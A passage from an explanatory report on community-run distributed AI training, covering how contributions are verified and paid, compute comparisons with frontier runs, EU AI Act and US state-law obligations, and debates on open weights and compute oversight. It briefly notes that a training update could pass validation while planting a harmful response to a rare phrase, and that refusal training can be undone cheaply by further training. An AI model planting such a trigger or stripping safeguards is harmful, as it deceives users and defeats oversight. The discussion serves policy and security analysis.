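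A home connection would still have been too slow. At 100 megabits per second, downloading the weights would have taken 83 minutes, while the trainer finished a round in about 22. The weights would have been almost four rounds old on arrival, and the system usually rejected rollouts generated with outdated weights.

Jaghouar and colleagues note that contributors' machines can use consumer GPUs, but a 62 GB model doesn't fit on any single gaming card, so a contributor would need several. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part. The report acknowledges 18 contributors by name, apparently including two of its authors, so most of the machines probably came from people or companies that had many.

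The improvement over the starting model was small.

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

An AIME year has 30 problems, so 2.2 points are less than one problem. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gain to the extensive reinforcement learning that Alibaba had already done on QwQ-32B, which also made the model less stable to train. The run lasted only two weeks. It showed that the system works, but it is weak evidence that contributors can make a good model much better.

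Like the game projects, INTELLECT-2 was more vulnerable to faults at the centre than to any one contributor. In trials, a software option meant to speed up training made the model collapse, so the team turned it off everywhere. Trial runs also collapsed after about 150 steps, once the model's choice of words began to get more random again.

Although Prime Intellect knew the outside network well, it did its next and larger run, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks that INTELLECT-3's success prepares the ground for larger distributed runs.

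Sending the weights may become much easier. In February 2026 Covenant AI presented PULSE, which, according to The TAO Daily, a site for Bittensor's community, cuts the traffic for new weights more than 100-fold while reproducing them exactly. The name, Patch Updates via Lossless Sparse Encoding, indicates that it sends only the differences between versions. This can work because a small correction often disappears when the program rounds a weight for storage, so the stored weight stays the same. At a hundredth of the size, INTELLECT-2's download would take about 50 seconds on a 100-megabit connection. The claim comes from the developer and was reported by a site that favours the developer.

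### How the organisers check contributions

Checking a rollout takes far less computing than producing it, which is not true of a self-play game. A language model generates text one token at a time, but it can process a finished text all at once. In TOPLOC, Prime Intellect's checking method, the contributor's machine records a short fingerprint of the model's internal numbers every 32 tokens, which slows generation by about 1%. A trusted machine later runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the fingerprints. This is up to 100 times as fast as generating the text. The comparison tolerates small differences between GPUs but detects altered weights or a less precise version of the model.

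Other checks deal with specific ways to cheat:

- A contributor could save work by stopping early. A rollout must therefore reach the maximum length or end with a stop signal to which the model gave a probability above 10%.
- A contributor could write the text with a small, fast model and run the large one over it once to obtain valid fingerprints. The text would then contain many tokens that the large model considers unlikely, and the checks look for this pattern.
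- A contributor could pick easy problems. The system therefore calculates the selection from the contributor's address, the round and the number of earlier submissions, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

The validators check a random sample of submissions, and contributors don't know which ones, so cheating on any submission is risky. A contributor whose submission fails loses a deposit and has to leave the network. The contributor's own machine ran the program that decided whether an answer was right. Among the checks that Jaghouar and colleagues list, the only one on the reported reward was that it fell within the permitted range, so a dishonest contributor could apparently report a wrong answer as correct.

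Covenant-72B needed a different method, because repeating a participant's 30 training steps would take as much computation as running them the first time. Its system, Gauntlet, tests whether an update helps. A validator measures how well the model predicts a small sample of text, applies the update and measures again. It does this for text assigned to the participant and for other text. If the update helps more with the other text, the participant receives a negative score, because they probably copied someone else's work or trained on something else. Each test is small and noisy, so the validator combines the results over time into a rating, as KataGo does with its rating games. Before averaging the updates, the system scales them to a common size so that one participant can't dominate the result.

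On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of those updates were applied to the model. The organisers kept spare participants so that anyone who left could be replaced immediately, but about 30% of the submitted work had no effect on the model, equivalent to the work of around 60 B200 GPUs at any one time.

Gauntlet measures how well the model predicts ordinary text. An update could pass if it slightly improved these predictions while also teaching the model a harmful response to one rare phrase. There is no public evidence that anyone tried this with Covenant-72B. Self-play has a similar weakness, because false games concentrated on one rare position are harder to notice than random errors.

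### Who takes part and what they earn

Most of these contributors are not volunteers. Covenant-72B's participants invested in hardware and worked for payment, whereas contributors to Lc0 and KataGo run a program unpaid on graphics cards they already own.

| Run | Who could join | Hardware for one participant | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lc0 and KataGo | anyone | one gaming card or more | none |
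| INTELLECT-1 | approved sponsors | eight H100s | none, the sponsors donated computing |
| INTELLECT-2 | anyone whose machine passed the tests | GPUs with room for a 62 GB model | rewards on a test version of the company's ledger |
| Covenant-72B | anyone | at least eight B200s | TAO |
| Pluralis, 7.5 billion weights | volunteers | can be a consumer GPU | none |

Like volunteers, INTELLECT-1's sponsors were donors, but the organisers chose them, and several were AI companies such as Hugging Face and Arcee AI. It is unclear whether INTELLECT-2's rewards had any cash value, because its ledger ran on a test network.

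cvj.ch's *Bittensor und TAO*, an explainer from a Swiss cryptocurrency news site, describes how Bittensor pays. The network consists of more than 128 subnets, each devoted to one kind of AI task, with room for up to 192 workers and 64 validators. The validators deposit TAO as security and grade the workers, and a formula combines the grades and divides up newly issued TAO. Subnets that perform poorly receive less or lose their place. Covenant AI ran the subnet that trained its model and set its rules.

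Payment attracts people who would not lend such an expensive machine for free, and it lets organisers replace participants who leave. It also gives people a reason to cheat that KataGo's contributors hardly have, so these systems need deposits, ratings and penalties. Payment also ties a training run to a volatile market. TAO lost about 15% of its value when Covenant AI announced its departure, according to The Block, and BlockEden.xyz puts the loss at 900 million dollars within twelve hours. The fall effectively cut the pay of anyone still working for TAO, though they had no part in the dispute.

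Projects open to outside contributors can still have central points of control. According to cvj.ch, a single foundation controls the process that confirms new entries on Bittensor's blockchain. In Covenant-72B, a validator decided whose work counted, and all updates passed through Cloudflare's storage service. Prime Intellect ran the servers that assigned tasks and registered machines for INTELLECT-2, and acknowledged that these servers could bring down the whole system.

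### The gap to the frontier

"Decentralised training" can also mean a large technology company spreading a run over several of its own data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, distinguishes this from communities training over the internet. Companies do it mainly to get enough electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that it is hard to find five gigawatts in one place, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a ten-gigawatt run over a dozen sites. Because such a company owns every machine and can connect its sites with its own fibre-optic cables, it avoids the trust and bandwidth problems of training with outside contributors.

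*Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of the field, compares INTELLECT-1 with Llama 3, which Meta trained using 16,000 H100s and 15 trillion tokens. By the six-FLOP rule, the largest Llama 3 model took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 600 times INTELLECT-1's total, although Llama 3 is older.

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest pre-training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the computing used to train the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which was already under way, falls within this range. The computing used in frontier runs has been growing about fivefold a year. If that continued, Covenant-72B's total would be about a five-thousandth of a frontier run's by late 2026.

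Epoch AI also estimated that the network that trained Covenant-72B ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and the largest AI data centres at 3 × 10²⁰, about 300 times faster. The first figure looks too high. Each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens in a 21-minute round, which is 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so 16.9 participants together reached about 7 × 10¹⁶. The gap was therefore probably closer to 4,000 times. A data centre running at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second could do all the arithmetic for Covenant-72B in less than half an hour. Clark compares the number of chips, which was about 160 for Covenant-72B and is tens or hundreds of thousands for a frontier model.

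Internet runs have been growing faster than centralised ones, about 20-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI calculates that they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. It does not expect this, because of the amount of hardware they would need rather than the slow connections. It thinks the known methods of saving bandwidth would allow much larger models if combined, though no one has yet tested the combination at scale.

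Epoch AI uses two precedents to estimate how much hardware outsiders might supply. Folding@home peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and 100 days at that speed would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, comparable to the training compute of GPT-4 and Llama 3. The computers that run Bitcoin are worth about 30 billion dollars, and an AI data centre built for that sum could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that the largest networks training models over the internet could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but will probably not match the frontier this decade.

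Folding@home's contributors were unpaid and Bitcoin's earn money, so the two precedents also suggest how much payment matters. The estimate based on Bitcoin allows a training run about 150 times as large as the one based on Folding@home. The Folding@home estimate is probably too high for language models, because that project could use any home computer, even one with little memory and a slow connection.

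## Who is legally responsible for a model trained by a community

Under the European Union's AI Act, whoever releases a general-purpose AI model under their own name is responsible for it. In a community run, this is usually the organiser and almost never the people who lent their computers. The law is least clear about runs with no company or other legal entity behind them. Networks that only play Go or chess are not general-purpose models, so these rules don't affect KataGo or Lc0. In the United States, the state laws on the largest models apply only to models trained with far more computing than any known community run has used.

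### Who could be responsible

Several parties take part in a community training run, and one organisation often fills several roles. In INTELLECT-2, for example, Prime Intellect designed the system, ran the servers and released the model.

| Party | Part in the run | Likely position under the AI Act, for a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | lend computers | not providers |
| Maintainers | write the software | not providers for that reason alone |
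| Server operator | collects the work and produces the weights | provider if it also coordinates the run and releases the model |
| Sponsors | give money or hardware | not providers, unless others develop the model for them and they release it |
| Publisher of the weights | releases the model under its own name | provider |
| Hosting site | stores the files for download | not a provider |

The entry for hosting sites is based on an example from the European Commission, which enforces these rules. The entries for contributors, maintainers and sponsors are inferred from the Act's definition of a provider.

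### What makes someone a provider

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a provider as a person, company, public authority or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not users pay. Because an individual can be a provider, organisers don't avoid a provider's duties merely by not founding a company. The Act also covers providers outside the EU if they release the model in the EU.

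Contributors don't meet this definition, because they neither release the model nor give it their name. The organiser is still responsible when volunteers do the computing, because the definition also covers having others develop a model.

However, the Act defines placing on the market as the first supply of a model in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity". The *Blue Guide*, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, links commercial activity to a business context. Non-profit organisations can meet that test, but occasional supply by charities or hobbyists in principle does not. A volunteer project that publishes new networks for years is hardly an occasional supplier, but it may have no business context. One could therefore argue that a purely voluntary project has no provider under the Act.

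The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two examples relevant to community-trained models. Someone who develops a model and uploads it to another organisation's repository remains the provider. When different people or organisations develop a model for a collaborative or consortium, which then releases it, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the collaborative itself. The Commission would decide case by case.

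The second example is the guidelines' only direct treatment of a model with many developers. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) summarises the test as one of facts and contracts. Volunteer runs seldom have contracts that allocate responsibility, so it would have to be decided on the facts. The most relevant facts are probably who controls the training server, who decides what to release and whose name the model carries.

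The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also don't cover liability law, so a person harmed by a model may have claims against someone other than its provider.

### Which models the rules cover

A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This is hard to measure, so the Commission's rule of thumb is that a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this figure because it is typical for a model with a billion weights and a large amount of training data.

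A model normally has to meet both parts of the test. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained specifically to play chess or video games, using 10²⁴ FLOP. It falls outside the rules because it can't generate text, speech, images or video, and its narrow range of skills confirms this. The test is a rule of thumb and has exceptions. A speech transcription model above the threshold is too narrow to count, and an unusually versatile model below it could still qualify.

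The Commission proposed a lower threshold during its consultation, but raised it after concluding that several of its examples were research models from universities and non-profit groups, which it did not consider representative of the models the Act should cover. The higher threshold helps small community runs such as INTELLECT-1, which used 6 × 10²² FLOP and would probably fall outside the rules.

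Organisers can estimate their total training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, running time and average utilisation, which volunteer projects rarely know. They can also use the six-FLOP rule, which needs no information about the contributors' machines. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%.

### What an open release changes

Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Article 53 exempts providers of open models from the first two duties, and Article 54 exempts them from appointing a representative.

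To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions, a model must have a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and pass it on. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, including its capabilities and limitations. A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use does not qualify, nor does one that requires large users to buy a separate licence. The European Commission accepts copyleft terms, so a model under a licence like the GPL can qualify, as can one under a permissive licence such as Apache or MIT. The Commission also allows proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

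In *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, a Linux Foundation Europe guide, Osborne (2025) describes the exemptions as good news for the open-source community. However, they don't cover the duties to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content. According to Recital 104, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, this is because publishing the weights doesn't necessarily reveal what data went into them or how the developers respected copyright. Organisers who choose all the training text can meet these duties themselves, but if contributors supplied their own text, the organisers would need information from each of them.

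According to *Recital 89*, developers of open-source tools and components other than general-purpose models should not bear the duties of companies that use them. Someone who only writes a training client and publishes it under an open licence should therefore not become responsible for a model that strangers train with it.

### Whether payment in tokens costs a project its exemption

A provider can lose the open-source exemption by making money from the model. The European Commission's examples include charging commercial users, selling support that the model doesn't work without, and offering the model only on a website that charges for access or shows advertising. Requiring users to hand over personal data also counts, except for security purposes.

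A project that pays contributors in tokens to train a model, then lets everyone download it for free, isn't charging for access. The payments should therefore not disqualify it from the exemption, but this is an inference, because neither the Act nor the guidelines mention such payments.

The position would be different if users needed tokens to obtain the model, because the tokens would be a price. The case is harder if the organisers own tokens that rise in value when they release a good model, because they then profit without charging anyone. A regulator could question whether the exemption applies, since the exclusion in *Recital 103* broadly covers components "provided against a price or otherwise monetised". The Commission's examples suggest that the organisers would keep the exemption, since users would have free access.

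The recital and the guidelines differ slightly on paid support. The recital counts support and other services related to the model as monetisation, while the guidelines allow them if they are optional and the model remains free to use. A project that sells optional services is therefore relying on the Commission's interpretation in the guidelines.

Payment could matter more to whether the provider rules apply at all. A run with paid contributors, investors and a tradable token looks much more like a commercial activity than Lc0 does, so its organiser would find it harder to argue that the rules don't apply. A project with a token can therefore fall within the Act even if it keeps its open-source exemption.

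### Above 10²⁵ FLOP

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the open-source exemption then no longer applies. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model has passed or will pass the threshold, and it may know this before training begins. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

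Providers can try to show that their model is not among the most capable, despite the amount of computing used to train it. The Commission does not accept planned safety measures as a reason to lift the classification. It can also designate a model below the threshold if that model is as capable or influential as the leading ones.

For ordinary general-purpose models, the European Commission's total includes only computing that contributes directly to updating the weights. For the systemic-risk threshold, it also includes computing used to produce synthetic training data, including data the developer later discarded. It does not count computing used to produce publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data.

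This exclusion could matter greatly for a community that uses reinforcement learning. Suppose a run takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spends 80% of it on rollouts, the same share as INTELLECT-2. If the project keeps its rollouts private, all of the computing counts and the model is above the threshold. If it publishes them all, only 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP counts under a literal reading, which is well below the threshold. The text is unclear on whether a project may exclude the computing behind data that it generated for its own model and published at the same time. The Commission's general rule is to count computing that adds to a model's capabilities, which would be a reason not to allow the exclusion.

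### People who modify a model

Someone who modifies another provider's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. As a guide, the European Commission treats a change as significant if it used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If modifiers can't know or estimate the original compute, they use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for one with systemic risk. Most fine-tuning will not reach this level, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Modifiers who do become providers need documentation, a copyright policy and a data summary for the modification only.

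INTELLECT-2, which continued the training of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, shows how the counting rules could affect a real project. Two weeks of 22-minute rounds, with 4,096 rollouts each, come to roughly 3.8 million rollouts. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, the training cluster needed about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about a fifth of the fallback limit. The contributors' machines did 4 to 4.5 times as much computing, and counting that too would bring the total to about the limit. But for ordinary models, only computing that directly updates the weights counts, so the rollouts probably don't count, and Prime Intellect would not have become a provider by this test.

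### What the Commission can do

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Providers that released a model before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can request information, evaluate a model, require safety measures, and tell a provider to restrict or withdraw the model.

Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A volunteer organiser with no turnover therefore faces the same €15 million ceiling as a small company, although the fine must be proportionate.

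The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the preferred first step. This works well with a company that has staff and lawyers, but a community may have nobody with authority to speak for it. Withdrawing a model is also less effective when its weights are open, because the provider cannot delete copies that others have downloaded.

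### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers general-use models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This threshold is ten times the EU's for systemic risk and about 200 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Developers of covered models must publish a report when they release one and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including that of affiliated companies, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Only these larger developers face civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

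New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it uses the same thresholds for computing and revenue.

The revenue threshold sensibly spares small companies, but it also spares a community with no income, however capable its model is. A community that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model would have to submit reports to California, but would face no civil penalty under SB 53 for failing to do so.

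SB 53 also doesn't make clear who would be the developer in such a run. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a model and has used or intends to use the required computing power. No single contributor would come near that amount. The organiser would qualify only if directing other people's computers counts as using their computing power. That seems the more natural reading, but the definition doesn't address it.

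### KataGo

KataGo is the easiest case because it closely matches the Commission's example of a chess model. It only plays Go and can't generate language, images or video, so it isn't a general-purpose model.

The amount of computing doesn't change this. If each of the public run's 5.4 billion recorded positions took about 1,600 playouts by a network the size of the largest one from 2019, the games alone used around 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That would exceed the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model, even if most of it doesn't count under the Commission's method.

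KataGo's program is also an AI system, which the Act treats separately from a model. Article 2, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts systems under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under the articles on prohibited practices or transparency. KataGo has an MIT licence, and analysing Go games is not a high-risk use, so its volunteers and developers almost certainly have no duties under the Act. A company that builds a closed product on KataGo can't use the exemption for that product, but it would have few duties for a Go analysis tool.

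### A 72-billion-weight model from paid contributors

Covenant-72B was trained with about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so it is probably a general-purpose model, but its training compute is only about a twentieth of the threshold for systemic risk.

Covenant AI is probably the provider, because it organised the run and released the model under its own name. This is an inference from the definition of a provider, since no authority has published a decision on the case. The paid contributors had no say in the release, and Bittensor, which hosted the run, didn't put its name on the model. Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor in April 2026 shouldn't affect its duties as provider.

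The model's Apache licence meets the Commission's conditions on use, modification and distribution. If Covenant AI also published the required information and doesn't make money from access to the model, it is exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing an EU representative. It would still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Because the model was released in March 2026, these duties applied immediately, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August.

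A volunteer who fine-tunes the model would become a provider only if they used more than about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Covenant AI's own chat version needed only about 1.3% as many tokens as the original training, so anyone else who had trained it would have stayed far below the limit.

### A run above 10²⁵ FLOP with no legal entity

The last case is hypothetical. A few people who know each other only online organise a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about what Folding@home could have supplied in 100 days at its peak speed. They publish a capable language model under a project name without founding a company or association.

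A project without a company can still have a provider under the EU AI Act, because a provider can be an individual. If one person controls the server and the release, the Commission would probably regard that person as the coordinator and therefore the provider. If control is shared, the project itself might be the provider. The Act's definition includes an "other body", but doesn't specify whether an informal online group is one or who would pay its fine.

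The organisers could reply that they never placed the model on the market because they have no commercial activity. If that argument succeeded, a model the Act presumes to be among the most capable would have no provider, and nobody would owe the safety duties. A regulator would have good reason to resist this result. The Act denies open models the exemption at this level because openness doesn't remove the risk, and the same reasoning applies to models released without a commercial motive. But the wording on commercial activity makes no exception for powerful models.

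Organisers willing to comply could estimate the computing in advance from the planned number of weights and tokens, and notify the Commission. They would find it much harder to protect the physical infrastructure if every participant held a full copy of the model on hardware the organisers had never seen. The guidelines don't explain how to apply this duty to such a run.

It is also unclear when a model trained this way counts as released. The Commission treats the first upload to a public repository as placing a model on the market, and regards different stages of its development as the same model. An open run that publishes early weights might therefore place its model on the market long before training ends, and a provider's duties would apply from then on.

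A series of smaller projects could create a similar gap. Suppose a company releases an open model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a community continues the training with another 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.05 × 10²⁵ is above the threshold for systemic risk, but the community's share is 31% of the original, below the one-third mark at which a modifier becomes a provider. The company isn't responsible for changes that others make unless they act on its behalf. Under these thresholds alone, nobody would have the additional duties for the new model. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the modification was significant enough to make the community's coordinator the provider.

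## Arguments for and against open release by communities

Supporters of open community training argue that it gives people without a data centre a capable model and the means to inspect and rebuild it. Opponents reply that nobody can withdraw such a model once it is released, and that nobody could stop a training run that has no organiser. So far, the risks that opponents describe come mostly from companies' open models, which are far stronger than any a community has trained. Go and chess networks hardly matter here, because the worst misuse of them is cheating at a game.

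### Access, scrutiny, reproducibility and power

Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, points out that most governments, universities and start-ups will never have the resources to build a leading model from scratch. They can adapt an open one to their own language and laws. Many businesses also prefer open models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites a congressional report on why American companies have come to depend on Chinese open-weight models. Part of its evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens that Americans requested through OpenRouter came from open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

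Companies trained the models behind these figures, so the figures don't show that anyone needs community training. Community training matters more when companies don't release their models, as with DeepMind's AlphaZero, and volunteers have to train a public substitute. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan similarly expect that community training of language models would become more significant if the companies that now publish weights stopped doing so.

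The best evidence that public scrutiny helps is the ring attack on KataGo, which researchers could find and others could check because anyone can download the network. But the weakness was harder to remove than to find, and new adversaries could still beat KataGo after a year of corrective training. Such scrutiny also requires only the weights, which companies publish too. Communities can go further by publishing the training data, but the data wouldn't show, for example, whether a contributor to Covenant-72B had sent updates that taught the model a harmful response to a rare phrase.

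Reproducibility depends even more on the data. Clark reports that Covenant AI trained almost entirely on DCLM, a public collection of web text. Another group could therefore train a similar model on the same text, but it could not repeat the run exactly because contributors came and went. LLM360's K2 shows that a project can be reproducible without volunteers. Volunteer projects have less to lose by publishing, however, because they have to send the weights to strangers anyway.

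The most ambitious argument is that distributed training could spread power more widely. Clark thinks it could move the frontier from a few companies with huge clusters to "a larger federated collective", but only if distributed training catches up with those companies. Kryś and colleagues add that cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and countries from economic and political dependence. They also see a possible technical advantage in access to private data, such as conversations or recordings from cars, because owners might let a model train on their own machines when they would not hand the data to a company.

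Open weights let many people use a model, but a few people may still decide how to train the next one. Large companies can adopt any method that improves decentralised training, so Kryś and colleagues expect them to keep their lead. Lending a computer also does not give anyone control over the model. Covenant-72B's contributors had no vote on how to train it, and a few accounts supply most of KataGo's data.

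### Why nobody can take a model back

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. It could do this because its customers had no copies of the weights. The publisher of an open model cannot switch off copies that people have downloaded, or make them install a corrected version.

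*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) makes this its first objection to open weights. Its second is that users can undo the safeguards. A chat model refuses dangerous requests mainly because its developer trained it to in a short final stage. This stage changes the weights, and anyone who has them can change them again with further training. That takes little computing compared with the original run, as Covenant AI's chat training did. A company that hosts its model can also filter requests and ban users, but these protections do not come with the weights.

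In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and many other organisations signed an open letter against broad restrictions on open-weight models. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*, the signatories acknowledged that developers have less control after release, but called for targeted safeguards instead.

Another problem with community runs is that contributors usually have the weights before anyone decides whether to release them. Each participant in INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B held a full copy of the model, and INTELLECT-2's contributors downloaded a new one every round. A company can test a finished model privately for months and then decide not to publish it, but in a run open to everyone, any participant could publish a copy first. Pluralis's method is an exception because each machine holds only a few layers.

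Kryś and colleagues argue that releasing a model's weights does not by itself spread the capability widely, because running a large model for many users takes specialised chips, usually in data centres. Governments can approach the companies that own this hardware. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) likewise argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act. Acting through such companies works better against large-scale misuse than against someone who needs only a few dangerous answers, which a single server can provide.

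### How much risk a community run adds

The relevant measure is marginal risk, meaning how much more harm people could do with a new model than with what they can already get. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, gives a range of three to seven months since the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. It warns that the estimates are incomplete, because they come from testing models in simple standard set-ups rather than in the coding tools companies train them for.

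Community models are far behind the leading open models of 2026. Covenant-72B performs only about as well as Meta's 2023 open model, so someone looking for help with a cyberattack would have no reason to choose it over a leading one. None of these models' weights can be recalled once released, so Covenant-72B adds very little to the risk.

A community could start from a strong open model instead of random weights, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-2. The result would then be a few months behind the leading models, as the company's open model was, rather than years behind. But INTELLECT-2 barely improved on its starting model. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which it did worse, though they are unsure whether the decentralised method caused this. Removing a model's safeguards takes so little computing that one person can do it alone.

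Marginal risk would rise if companies stopped publishing weights, because a community's model might then be the strongest one available. The access argument is also strongest in this situation, so both the benefit and the danger of community training would increase.

These estimates concern general ability, and nobody has a good way to convert months of lag into expected harm. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications, had the same difficulty in its 2024 study of open weights. It concluded that even with perfect forecasts of model performance, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

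### Oversight through computing

Governments that want to know who is training powerful models can look at the hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms, for four reasons. Large clusters are detectable because they need land, electricity and cooling. Sellers can refuse to supply hardware to someone, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Regulators can count chips and calculate how much arithmetic they can do. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so regulators have few suppliers to check.

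Electricity use shows how large the difference in visibility can be. Kryś and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2025 at well over 100 megawatts, as much as about 80,000 households use. A server with eight B200 chips draws up to about 14 kilowatts, so the 20 participants in Covenant-72B needed less than 0.3 megawatts in total, spread across many places, which no power company would notice.

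Kryś and colleagues think distributed training weakens oversight because a run spread over many sites is harder to detect than one in a single building. The same methods could also help someone evade rules based on computing thresholds, so the researchers want cloud providers to verify their customers and share information. They worry most about a future run with no central coordinator, in which the participants' machines check one another's work and carry on when some drop out. A government would have no one it could order to stop the run, which is known as the "no off-switch" problem.

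*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that frontier training happens in identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile". It argues that if distributed training keeps growing, governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs within a decade. It also discusses a more sceptical view, which it attributes to Mueller, that AI computing is ordinary distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over all such infrastructure.

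The existing community runs do not support such strong conclusions. They are thousands of times smaller than frontier runs, so missing one would not mean missing a frontier model. The large ones also depend on scarce data-centre chips. Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication methods change how people can combine chips but do not reduce the number they need, and they expect export controls on chips to remain useful.

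Open runs are also easy to find, because they have to advertise for contributors. Prime Intellect and Covenant AI announced theirs, KataGo publishes daily counts, and a regulator could follow any of them by joining. The worry about undetected training therefore applies much more to a single secretive organisation with many sites than to a community.

Runs such as INTELLECT-2 and Lc0 can also be shut down, because they depend on central servers. According to Kryś and colleagues, no training protocol had become fully decentralised by mid-2025, though Prime Intellect had made this a goal. Stopping a run would become a more serious problem if someone reached that goal at a useful scale. Until then, a government that can identify the organisers can order them to stop a run, but it cannot have copies of the model retrieved once they are released.

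### What governments have decided

American policy has favoured open weights under two administrations. In July 2024, under President Biden, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government watch for risks but not restrict the weights of the systems then available. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and called for "leading open models founded on American values", according to FedScoop. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) notes that some officials worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge.

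Strong Chinese open models made the question more urgent in 2026. Some officials considered restricting them, and the industry responded with the July letter. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary framework under which companies submit advanced models to the government before release. On 4 August the White House told AI companies that the framework would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

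The decision may not be final. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials at the same meeting said an extension to open models was under consideration. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

An opinion piece in the *Washington Examiner*, *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), defended the exemption, arguing that open and closed models have different life cycles and security properties, so identical checks would produce paperwork without equal protection. Tech Policy Press published the opposing view that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks, although banning the models would be a terrible idea. The second argument is stronger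 for companies than for communities whose contributors already have copies of the model. Before release, a company has the only copy of an open model, just as it does of a closed one, and testing matters more because the company can't switch the open model off later.

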